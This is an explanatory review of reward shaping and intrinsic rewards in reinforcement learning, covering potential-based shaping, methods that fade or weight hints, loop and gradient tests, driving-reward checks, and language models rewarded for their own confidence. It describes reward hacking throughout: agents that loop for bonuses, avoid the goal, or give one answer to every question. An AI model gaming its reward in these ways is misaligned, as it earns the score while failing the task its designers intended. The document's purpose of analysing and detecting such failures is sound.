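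Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested shaping rewards in nine-by-nine grids where a line of wall or lava had a single opening. Their PPO agents saw only a five-by-five or seven-by-seven area. Two of the rewards used potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest walkable path. Both provably leave the best policy essentially unchanged. In the lava grid, agents with the path-based potential learned faster than agents without shaping, but those with the straight-line potential did not. A third bonus rewarded progress toward the goal without penalizing moves away from it, so it was not potential-based. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task.

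The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This may be partly because of the rule that sets the final potential to zero. Halfway to the goal the potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Dying is never the best policy, because an agent that dies collects the same total shaping reward as one that reaches the goal but misses the task reward. But an agent that has not yet found the goal can learn only from the immediate rewards.

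A limited view caused a different failure. In the grid with a wall, some agents with the path-based potential and a five-by-five view got stuck in loops and never learned the task. This potential gives a small reward for standing still, up to 0.01 per step at the starting distance, which could have caused the loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still gave the agent a small penalty instead, but the loops remained. Looping was not the best policy under either reward, because going to the goal would have earned almost the same shaping reward and up to 1 point more for the task.

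## What helps when no such guarantee applies?

A designer who cannot write a hint as a potential can still limit the hint's effect on the final policy. Three methods do this by learning about the task separately and controlling how much the hint influences the agent's actions. A fourth uses an added reward that eventually stops favouring one policy over another. All four have worked in published tests, but each needs information the designer may not have, and none can correct a wrong task reward.

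### Fading the hint out

Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which lost its early gains in Montezuma's Revenge, does not change the reward at all in its original form. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the agent two sets of values. Q estimates future task reward, and a second set, here called A, estimates the future reward from hints. The agent picks the action with the highest

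Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a),

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent acts on Q alone, which has only ever learned from the task reward.

In the earlier waypoint grid, each further step of waiting costs the robot 0.073 in Q and gains it 0.09 in A, with γ = 0.9. It therefore stops waiting once ξ drops below 0.81, which takes 20 episodes if C = 100. With γ = 0.99, waiting costs only 0.0097, and the robot needs 90 episodes. (This assumes accurate values and a time limit on episodes. Without a limit, the waiting robot would never finish an episode, and ξ would never fall.)

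Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES in a four-cell grid with hints that rewarded moving away from the goal, and the agent still learned the shortest route. With helpful hints, it learned faster than an agent without hints, both in the grid and in two larger tasks. But they chose the fading speed to suit the hints, with C = 5 for the bad ones and C = 50 for the good ones, which a designer can't do without knowing how good the hints are. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and stop using good advice too early.

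### Letting task performance set the weight

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replace the schedule with a constraint. The agent maximises the sum of its task and intrinsic rewards, but it must earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task would. Since nobody knows how much that is, their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), also trains a policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The mixed policy maximises

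(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward,

and the weight changes during training:

α ← α − β(J_mixed − J_task).

Here J is the task reward that each policy earns, and β is a step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the task reward is given more weight. The policies take turns collecting experience for each other to learn from, which works only if they behave similarly.

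Chen and colleagues started α at 0.5 and set β to 0.005. With γ = 0.9, this starting α would be enough to get the waypoint robot to the goal, since 1.5 × 0.729 = 1.09 is more than the 0.9 for waiting. With γ = 0.99, α would have to reach about 8.3. Each update would add about 0.005 × 0.97 to α, so this would take about 1,600 updates, even if the task-only policy already reached the goal.

The main test covered 61 Atari games, with RND as the intrinsic reward. Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that one method would outscore another across the games. RND with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of outscoring no intrinsic reward, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring no intrinsic reward and a 0.59 probability of outscoring an RND bonus that faded on a schedule. In most games α rose during training, much as it would under a fading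 schedule. In Carnival, however, it fell late in training while the score jumped, so the agent apparently needed more exploration then.

In the games where RND helps, EIPO scored only slightly higher on average than the best fixed-weight version (436 against 427), and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. Its gains were also less consistent when it used the intrinsic curiosity module instead of RND, possibly because the starting weight and step size suited RND better.

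The constraint has no effect until one of the policies finds some task reward. Until then, both values of J are zero and α does not change, so an agent watching a noisy TV could keep watching it.

### A separate agent for the task

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) train a main agent that never receives the shaped reward. A second agent, the guide, learns from the shaped reward and at first chooses 95% of the actions. Both agents learn from all the experience, with a correction for actions the other chose. After a while, the guide's share of the actions falls steadily to zero.

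They tested this in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, with three tasks: attacking enemy units, producing combat units and winning a match. In the "short" handover, the guide's share stayed at 95% for 800,000 steps, then fell to zero over the next million. In the "long" handover, it stayed at 95% for two million steps, then fell to zero over the next seven million. Some agents also skipped learning updates from batches of experience that contained no reward. The table gives the average task reward per episode over ten runs.

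| Training method | Attacking | Producing units | Winning (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short handover, skipping empty batches | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long handover, skipping empty batches | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Guide keeps half the choices | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |

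The scores do not show how differently the agents behaved. In the production task, the shaped reward gave 1 point for harvesting a resource, 1 for returning it and 7 for each combat unit. Agents trained on this reward gathered every resource on the map before building any units, which would leave them defenceless against an early attack. After a short handover with empty batches skipped, the main agent gathered and built at the same time. In one example, it had three combat units by time step 890, while an agent trained on the shaped reward took until step 1,410.

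A long handover did better at winning matches, but in the production task the main agent copied the guide's habit of gathering first. Withholding the shaped reward from the main agent therefore doesn't fully protect it, because it learns from experience selected by the guide. If the guide had settled at a waypoint, that experience would be almost entirely waiting. Skipping empty batches helped in some cases and hurt in others, and Huang and Ontañón call the results inconclusive.

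### What mistake does an added reward correct?

The methods described so far use whatever hint the designer provides. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) instead ask why a hint helps or misleads. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes the agent's situation, s, and everything it has observed, h. The agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and updates these probabilities as it learns. Information can then be valuable because it changes what the agent does later.

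Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed providing 21 points of food per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of providing 150 per step and otherwise provides nothing, and each trip between the plants uses up 5 points. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Trying the bush, and returning if it is empty, is worth 600. But if the caterpillar assumes it will never change its plan, it values moving to the bush at 280, so it never goes. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common learning algorithms make this mistake, and that exploration bonuses help by compensating for it.

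They divide the value of a state into two parts:

- *Value of opportunity* is what the situation s would be worth to an ideal learner that knew only what it knew at the start.
- *Value of information* is how much the observations in h add to that.

On the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. Learning there that the bush was full would raise the caterpillar's total value to 2,845, a gain of 2,245. Learning that it was empty would lower the total to 420, a loss of 180. On average, finding out for free would be worth about 62. A noisy TV provides endless observations, but they have zero value because they don't help the agent earn more.

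Error-seeking and error-minimising rewards can both fail when prediction error is a poor guide to value. An error-seeking reward is meant to correct an agent that undervalues information. It works when prediction errors indicate something useful to learn, but fails at the noisy TV, where they do not. An error-minimising reward is meant to correct an agent that overvalues the opportunity in unpredictable places. It works when unpredictability means danger, as with the fireballs in Doom, but fails in a safe environment, where the agent may stare at a wall instead of exploring.

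The remedy is to measure prediction error only for things that matter. Lidayan and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that avoids Times Square because it cannot predict the advertisements. The taxi would stop avoiding the square if it were penalised only for failing to predict things that could cause accidents, such as the positions of other vehicles. The designer has to know what matters, however, and cannot learn this from the theory.

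Some rewards, such as empowerment, correct both mistakes. Empowerment encourages an agent to try varied actions but avoid places where its actions would stop having predictable effects. This helps explain why empowerment-seeking agents, which usually prefer open space, sometimes shut themselves into a small corner in earlier experiments with predators or flowing lava.

### A reward that cannot be exploited forever

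Lidayan and colleagues also extend potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history:

F = γφ(h') − φ(h).

When a designer uses reinforcement learning to search for a good learning algorithm, any reward of this form leaves the best algorithm unchanged. For an ordinary agent learning a policy, the proven guarantee is weaker and also requires that φ never fall during training and that it have an upper limit. Then, for any small ε > 0, after some point in training the policy that maximises the shaped reward is less than ε worse at the task than the best policy.

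As with ordinary potentials, the shaping total over an episode of N steps is γᴺφ(end) − φ(start), so shaping can favour one policy over another only through the final value of φ. A score that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually level off. After that, the agent's policy cannot raise φ by ε or more in an episode, so shaping cannot rank it above a policy that outperforms it on the task by at least ε.

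For example, suppose an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a task reward, and φ is the number of different levers it has tried. With γ = 0.9 and k levers already tried, pulling a new one earns a shaping reward of 0.9(k + 1) − k = 0.9 − 0.1k, while repeating an old one earns −0.1k, which is always 0.9 less. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns a shaping reward of −10, so only the task reward distinguishes the levers. In Lidayan and colleagues' experiment, an agent with this shaping reward tried more levers than one without it and still settled on the lever that gave the task reward. An agent with a bonus for varied recent choices kept switching between that lever and the others.

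The proof assumes that all episodes are equally long. Suppose φ has levelled off at 10 and γ = 0.99. The final term is 9.0 if the agent ends the episode after 10 steps but 1.3 after 200, so the agent gains 7.7 by ending the episode early. To prevent this, the designer has to add the shaping rewards for the missing steps when an episode ends early.

Lidayan and colleagues did this in Mountain Car, where a car must swing back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching the flag ends the episode. They first added a bonus of four times the car's distance from the lowest point. This outweighed the step cost whenever the car was more than 0.25 units away, so the agent learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but did not speed up learning, possibly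 because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far worked best, with the agent exploring further and reaching the flag sooner.

Prediction error does not meet the conditions, because it rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two parts. One is an ordinary potential for unfamiliar states, and the other rewards the best accuracy the agent's model has achieved so far on a fixed set of observations. In a row of eight states with a noisy TV near the start and the task reward at the far end, an agent with a large enough weight on ordinary curiosity got stuck at the TV. With the two-part reward, the agent reached the far end sooner than an agent with no bonus. However, the researchers set the unfamiliarity scores by hand, with the highest in the half of the row nearest the reward, so that part also hinted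 at where the reward was. The accuracy part helped on its own, which is better evidence for the method.

The theorem also gives no deadline. An agent may pursue the added reward for most of its training before φ levels off.

### How many wrong hints can an agent tolerate?

In *Navigating Errors*, Edmondson and Petrick tested agents whose hints were sometimes the opposite of what the designer intended. The hints led to the goal along the edges of a map, while agents without hints preferred a diagonal route, so an agent's route showed whether it was following the hints. The researchers reversed 0% to 50% of the hints at random and trained each agent 15 times per setting.

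| Algorithm | Task | Error rate at which training became unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | Grid | Above 35% |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | Grid | Above 10% |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | Continuous maze | Above 20% |
| PPO | Continuous maze | Above 30% |

Even a 10% error rate roughly doubled the time that tabular Q-learning needed at first. DQN was unstable but usually recovered, and only one of its 60 runs with error rates up to 30% failed to find a good policy. Edmondson and Petrick suggest that DQN and SAC are affected more because they store past rewards and learn from the same wrong hint repeatedly. Recalculating hints at each update might help, but they did not test this.

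Averaging explains much of the tolerance for wrong hints. If a hint is worth H and has the wrong sign with probability e, its average is (1 − 2e)H. At an error rate of 30%, the average hint still has the right sign and 40% of its original strength. At 50%, the average is zero and only noise remains. The noise is itself harmful, since PPO could learn the maze without hints but failed completely at a 50% error rate.

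These results don't apply to most of the behaviours described in earlier sections. Random errors average out, but a waypoint bonus is wrong in the same way on every visit, so more experience reinforces the error. An overall error rate of 10% could be harmless if the errors are scattered, but could trap the agent if they all occur in one place.

### Comparing the methods

According to Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey of shaping rewards that change during training, the relationship between how fast these rewards adapt and how stably the agent learns is unresolved. This affects all four methods, since each changes the added reward's influence during training. All four also treat the task reward as correct. None would have sent the CoastRunners boat back to the course, because the boat was circling for the game's own score.

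| Method | What the designer needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fading (PIES) | A hint of any form, and a schedule that suits its quality | A bad hint lasts too long, or the agent gets worse when a useful one ends |
| Automatic weighting (EIPO) | A task reward that the agent can find, plus a suitable starting weight and step size | Nothing limits the added reward until the agent finds some task reward |
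| Separate agents (Action Guidance) | A guide that reaches the task reward, and a suitable handover time | A short handover fails on hard tasks, and a long one passes on the guide's habits |
| Bounded, rising potential | A measure of progress that never falls and has a limit, plus a correction for episodes that end early | The agent pursues the measure for a long time before it levels off |

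## How can a designer detect an unintended stable behaviour?

A designer can catch many unintended behaviours before training by working out whether an agent could earn more reward by looping, stalling or crashing than by doing the task. After training, the designer can record where the agent spends its time and compare the result with a baseline, because some agents linger at walls even when they get no reward.

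### Searching for profitable loops

Four cells of a larger map form a square, with A and B on top and C and D below them. The goal is one step beyond D, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. The designer prefers the top route, so she gives the agent a bonus of 0.2 for stepping from A to B.

With γ = 0.9, going to the goal through B is worth 0.2 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.01. Stepping back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.2 every second step, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9²) = 1.05, so the agent never goes to the goal.

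The obvious repair, subtracting 0.2 for stepping from B back to A, still lets the agent return to A through D and C without a penalty and earn the bonus again. With γ = 0.9, this circuit is worth 0.58, so the agent goes to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the circuit is worth 5.08 and the goal is worth 1.18, so the agent circles.

| Shaping reward (γ = 0.9) | Back and forth between A and B forever | Round the square forever | Top route from A to D minus bottom route |
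|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for A to B | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| The same, and −0.2 for B to A | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| Potential of 0.2 at B and 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loop with a positive total is a warning sign, but it may be harmless. The distance-based potential in an earlier example gave 0.0199 for each round trip, and it was safe because every alternative from the same cell earned the same total. The designer should therefore compare the totals of different paths from the same state. If the map is too large to list loops by hand, a program can find the paths with the highest and lowest shaping totals from each state. If the two totals are equal for every state, the shaping reward favours no path.

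### Is the reward the gradient of a potential?

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turn this comparison into a form of calculus. They treat the potential-based formula, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), as the gradient of Φ, and call a reward conservative if all infinite paths from the same state have the same discounted total reward. They prove that a reward is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of some bounded potential.

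Their quicker test compares pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end states. They call such a pair a diamond, and the difference between its two totals the curl. The last column of the table gives the curl for one diamond. A single nonzero curl proves that no potential exists, so here the test detects the failed repair without a search for loops.

A curl of zero on every diamond proves that a potential exists only if any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. A grid in which the agent can undo every move meets this condition, because the agent can return to the starting state after either move. A goal that ends the episode violates it. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per step passes every diamond test because both paths in a diamond have two steps, but with γ = 0.99 an agent could collect a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 by never finishing.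 For tasks that end, the designer needs the full comparison of endless paths, counting a finished episode as zero reward forever.

Jenner and colleagues also show how to split any reward into a gradient and a remainder. If we ignore discounting and weight all moves equally, the failed repair splits into the gradient of a potential, which is harmless, and a remainder of 0.05 for each clockwise step and −0.05 for each anticlockwise one. The remainder shows that the agent has a reason to circle clockwise.

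A failed gradient test shows that the agent has an incentive to circle, but the designer still has to decide whether that is a fault, because circling is sometimes the goal. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to collect data along the edge of the region where its simulator was reliable. A reward for being at the edge made the agent "park" at one spot. They point out that a pure gradient (without discounting) gives no net reward for a closed loop, so they added a term that rewards movement along the edge. The agent then kept moving around the edge in a two-dimensional simulation.

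These checks matter more now that language models write reward code. Bahrpeyma warns that such code can contain cycles that an agent can repeat to gain reward, but lists automated structural checks and counterexample searches as research directions, not standard tools.

Many intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's history, so a designer cannot test them by comparing paths on a map. The designer can instead solve a tiny environment exactly, as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) does for several rewards. In a three-state example, every optimal policy under one of these rewards chose a random state that carried no useful information and stayed there, even though the reward favours an even spread of visits over states and so seems likely to encourage exploration.

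### Sanity checks from driving

Some faults come from the sizes of the rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four reveals a problem:

- The reward includes shaping that has no safety guarantee.
- It ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from people.
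- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It encourages a bad behaviour that trained agents show.

The other four are warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and found that 13 clearly used shaping rewards. They looked closely at eight of those, and none separated the shaping reward from the true one. They also compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate scored the crash higher.

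To see how this happens, take a 10 km trip with an invented reward of 1 point per metre and a penalty of 100 for crashing. A crash halfway scores 4,900, and staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 6,000 fixes the order, since the crash now scores −1,000. But it does not make the reward cautious. If a successful trip scores 10,000, driving is as good as staying parked when the probability of success, p, satisfies

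10,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 1/11. The reward thus favours driving even if ten trips in eleven end in a crash, or about one crash every 6 km. Reaching one crash per 100,000 km would take a penalty of 100 million points.

None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, though one of the nine was for a racing game. But a very large penalty can make an agent that has not yet learned to drive stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

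One recommended test for a suspicious behaviour in a trained agent is to calculate the return of the path it took, then change the path just enough to remove the behaviour and calculate the return again. If the worse of the two paths has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Trial and error catches blatant loopholes, but the designer may then train the final agent for longer than any of the test agents, which gives it more time to find subtle ones.

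*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It considers driving so complex that checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour is impractical.

The check on preference order is easier to automate. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turned it into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks pairs of recorded runs, and the score measures how well these rankings match the order of the runs' returns. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties and the reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

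In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of runs if the practitioner had seen the score, and in 20% if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because each group had only five or six people. The score also covers only the runs in the comparison set, so a reward could score 1 and still favour a loop that appears in none of those runs.

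### What visit frequencies add

Recording how often an agent visits each state can reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Comparing only the agent's actions with its earlier ones can miss such a behaviour. For example, an agent that turns left instead of right at one junction may choose the same actions as before on 99 steps out of 100 but spend all 99 in a different room.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often an agent takes each action in each state. An agent's return depends only on this measure and the reward. The paper defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when the written reward correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but an agent that optimises the written reward earns less true reward than the base policy does.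 In the paper's experiments, penalising agents for moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure led to higher true reward.

Distance from a baseline does not always distinguish a fault from an improvement, though. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in several grid worlds: a safe one, one that exploited a flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty on distance from the safe policy could rank the policy trained on the true reward above both of the others, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

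### Edge-keeping in MiniGrid

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, measured how much intrinsic rewards change where agents go. They tested seven reward schemes on five maps from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms and doors. The baseline scheme gave agents only the task reward. The other six added a bonus for rarely seen states (State Count), a bonus for choosing actions more randomly (Max Entropy) or the intrinsic curiosity module's reward (ICM). Each of the three was tested with and without generalized reward matching (GRM), which offsets every bonus with a later penalty.

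The experiment used PPO to train ten agents for each combination of map and scheme. The paper gives the training length as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places. Its settings, 1,000 rounds of 16 × 128 frames, imply about 2 million.

For the heatmaps, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues ran each agent for 5,000 steps on one layout of the map, early in training and at the end. They also ran the finished agents on ten random layouts and calculated a divergence from the baseline:

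(1/N) Σ |S(i, j) − S'(i, j)|,

where N is 5,000, and S and S' are the numbers of steps that the two agents spent in cell (i, j). The score is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 2 if they share no cells. Half the score is the share of time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other, so 0.40 means 20%.

| Added reward | DoorKey, 8×8 | Empty, 16×16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
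|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| State Count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Max Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In the smaller DoorKey map, the shortest route to the key and the door runs through the middle of the first room, so keeping to the edges was a fault. Agents with State Count or Max Entropy still visited the edges at the end of training, as did those with ICM and GRM. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that this may be reward hacking. But the baseline agents also sometimes reached the key by a route near the edge, so the heatmaps do not show that the added rewards caused this behaviour.

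In the Empty map, the best route followed the edge. The agent starts in the top-left corner facing right, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and each turn takes a step. Following the top wall and then the right wall takes 27 steps (26 moves and one turn), while a staircase through the middle can take 51. Max Entropy agents took the top route almost exclusively and came closer to the ideal than the baseline agents, which sometimes went along the bottom. The Max Entropy agents' divergence was 0.77, among the highest on that map, because they had improved on the baseline.

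RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, shows even more clearly that the score needs a second measure beside it. ICM scored 0.77 and produced the most direct route of the three plain intrinsic rewards. Max Entropy scored 0.99, and its agents went to the red door but appeared to ignore the blue one. In FourRooms, where the agent searches for a randomly placed goal, the high scores did mostly accompany lower task reward. All the agents with an added reward earned less task reward than the baseline on average, except those with Max Entropy and GRM. The heatmaps for Max Entropy and ICM show too much wandering within rooms.

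GRM lowered the divergence of Max Entropy and ICM in FourRooms and RedBlueDoors but raised it in the other two maps. These results are consistent with GRM's guarantee, which covers only the best policy.

The table doesn't include a score comparing one group of baseline agents with another. Two of the ten baseline agents failed to learn DoorKey and two failed to learn RedBlueDoors, so two such groups could differ considerably. Without that score, we can't tell how much of a result such as 0.40 comes from the added reward rather than chance. The fifth map, a 16×16 DoorKey, has no scores because the baseline never learned it. State Count agents learned it in four of ten runs, and in six of ten with GRM.

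The experiment followed an earlier one by Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), reported in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. The earlier experiment used longer training and five runs per setting. State Count spread the agent's visits most evenly, while Max Entropy sometimes confined the agent to certain regions. Kayal and colleagues also tested DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning several "skills" that a classifier can tell apart by the states they visit. DIAYN agents often focused on corners, probably because corners are easy to distinguish. An agent may therefore sit in a corner because of a reward unrelated to predictability.

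After further training on the task, the DIAYN agents had also visited the largest share of cells on three of the four maps. That measure counts a cell after a single visit, so it can be high even if the agent spends most of its time in a few places. The timing of rewards can reveal a similar problem. On the large DoorKey map, Max Entropy agents first reached the goal after about 595,000 frames on average, compared with 1.09 million for ICM agents. But the Max Entropy agents took 3.3 million frames to reach it a third time, while the ICM agents took 1.68 million.

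### How long would an agent stay at a wall anyway?

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' baseline agents favoured the edges of the first DoorKey room early in training, when they had found few rewards. A calculation that appears in neither study suggests that the way MiniGrid agents move may be part of the reason.

In a hypothetical example, an agent on a line of cells receives no reward. On each step it moves forward with probability p, turns around with probability q, and otherwise does nothing. If it faces the wall in an end cell, moving forward has no effect.

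In the long run, the agent spends equal time in every combination of cell and direction, except when it faces a wall. Elsewhere it can leave its current combination by moving or turning, with probability p + q. Facing a wall, it can leave only by turning, with probability q, so it stays (p + q)/q = 1 + p/q times as long. An interior cell has two ordinary directions, for a total of 2. An end cell has one ordinary direction and one that faces the wall, for a total of 2 + p/q. The ratio is

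(2 + p/q)/2.

If the agent moves forward as often as it turns, it spends 1.5 times as long in an end cell as in an interior one. The ratio rises to 5.5 if it moves forward nine times as often as it turns.

By contrast, an agent that steps up, down, left or right at random visits every cell equally often, including those at walls and in corners, if a blocked move leaves it in place. This is because it has a one-in-four chance of arriving in any given cell from each of four sides, counting a bump as an arrival from the blocked side. Even visits are therefore the right baseline for Lyons and Herrmann's grid, where extra time at the walls would be evidence of an incentive. MiniGrid agents have a direction and turn 90 degrees at a time, so the formula for the line does not apply exactly, but they too can get stuck facing a wall until they turn.

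### A sequence of tests

If an agent spends 40% of its time beside walls, the designer should first compare it with an agent that picks the same kinds of actions at random and with several agents trained on the task reward alone. The agents trained on the task reward can themselves be stuck. Heatmaps in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show that agents without an added reward stayed mostly near their starting point early in training. The differences among the trained baseline agents show how much variation to expect from chance, and task scores show whether a difference from them is an improvement.

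The designer should also make separate heatmaps for different stages of training, as Bhaskara and Wang did for their half-noisy grid. Their critic-based agent explored broadly at first and later concentrated on the learnable half. An average over the whole run would obscure this shift.

Next, the designer removes the added reward and trains new agents from scratch. If they stay at the walls just as much, the added reward is probably not the cause. If they don't, the designer can continue training the original agent without the added reward. If it stays at the walls while the new agents do the task, it is probably stuck in a local optimum it reached during its earlier training.

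A designer can move the walls to test whether the agent is attracted to them or to a particular place. If the agent keeps returning to the same coordinates, something else there may be attracting it, such as a waypoint bonus or a source of noise. If it spends its time near the walls' new positions instead, the walls matter, but a randomly moving agent would shift too, so the designer needs to compare the two on the new map. A trained agent may also behave oddly because the map is unfamiliar, and retraining it there would rule this out.

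Finally, the designer can test whether the behaviour is self-restoring by moving both the trained agent and the random one away from the wall and counting how often each returns. Neither MiniGrid study did this. If the trained agent returns in 18 trials out of 20 and the random one in 17, the room may be too small for either agent to avoid the walls.

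## Do language models trained on confidence or step-by-step rewards behave the same way?

They largely do. Language models rewarded for their own confidence can end up giving the same answer to every question, and models rewarded for each reasoning step can pad their answers with empty steps. But unlike the robots in earlier sections, a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, so rewarding its confidence often improves the model before making it worse.

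A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy gives every possible next token a probability, based on the question and the text so far. When researchers train a model on mathematics, a program usually compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0, called the task reward. Correct answers are expensive to collect, so researchers have also tried rewards that the model can calculate from its own output.

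### Formulas for confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rewards. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual training just described. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the answer, π_t is the model's probability distribution for token t, H is entropy, and U is a distribution that makes every token equally likely.

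| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among several the model gives, otherwise 0 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/n) Σ log π_t(token written) |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(π_t) |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) |
| Probability | The product of π_t(token written) over all tokens |

None of these formulas uses the correct answer. The trajectory-level reward closely resembles SMiRL's reward for familiar states, log p(s). A language model writes the text it is predicting, so it can make that text predictable by always writing the same thing, just as an agent in a dark room avoids surprise by staying there.

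### Why a single answer scores best

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, each one token long, and the model gives A with probability p. The table shows the average rewards, with entropy and self-certainty in bits. It assumes that the vote counts enough of the model's answers for the likelier one to win.

| p | Majority vote | Either entropy reward | Self-certainty | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
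|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.97 | 0.03 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.47 | 0.74 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 2.33 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no upper limit | 100% | 0% |

Every reward is highest when the model always answers A, even if B is right.

He and colleagues calculate that if each round of training reached the best policy for that round, the odds of the answer that wins the vote would be multiplied by e^(1/β) each time. Here β is the weight on a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, p would rise from 0.6 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. Real training moves only part of the way to that policy each round, but according to their theorem it still ends at p = 1 if the same answer keeps winning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

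Chance can decide which answer takes over. With p = 0.6 and only seven answers in the vote, B wins 29% of the time.

A model can also get the full reward from the vote every time while ignoring the question. If it answers 0 to everything, its answers always agree.

### Early gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on self-certainty alone. For each of 7,500 mathematics problems, the model wrote seven answers. Training made an answer more likely if its self-certainty was above the average of the seven, and less likely if it was below. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

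| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The model trained on self-certainty did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on correct answers, and better at programming.

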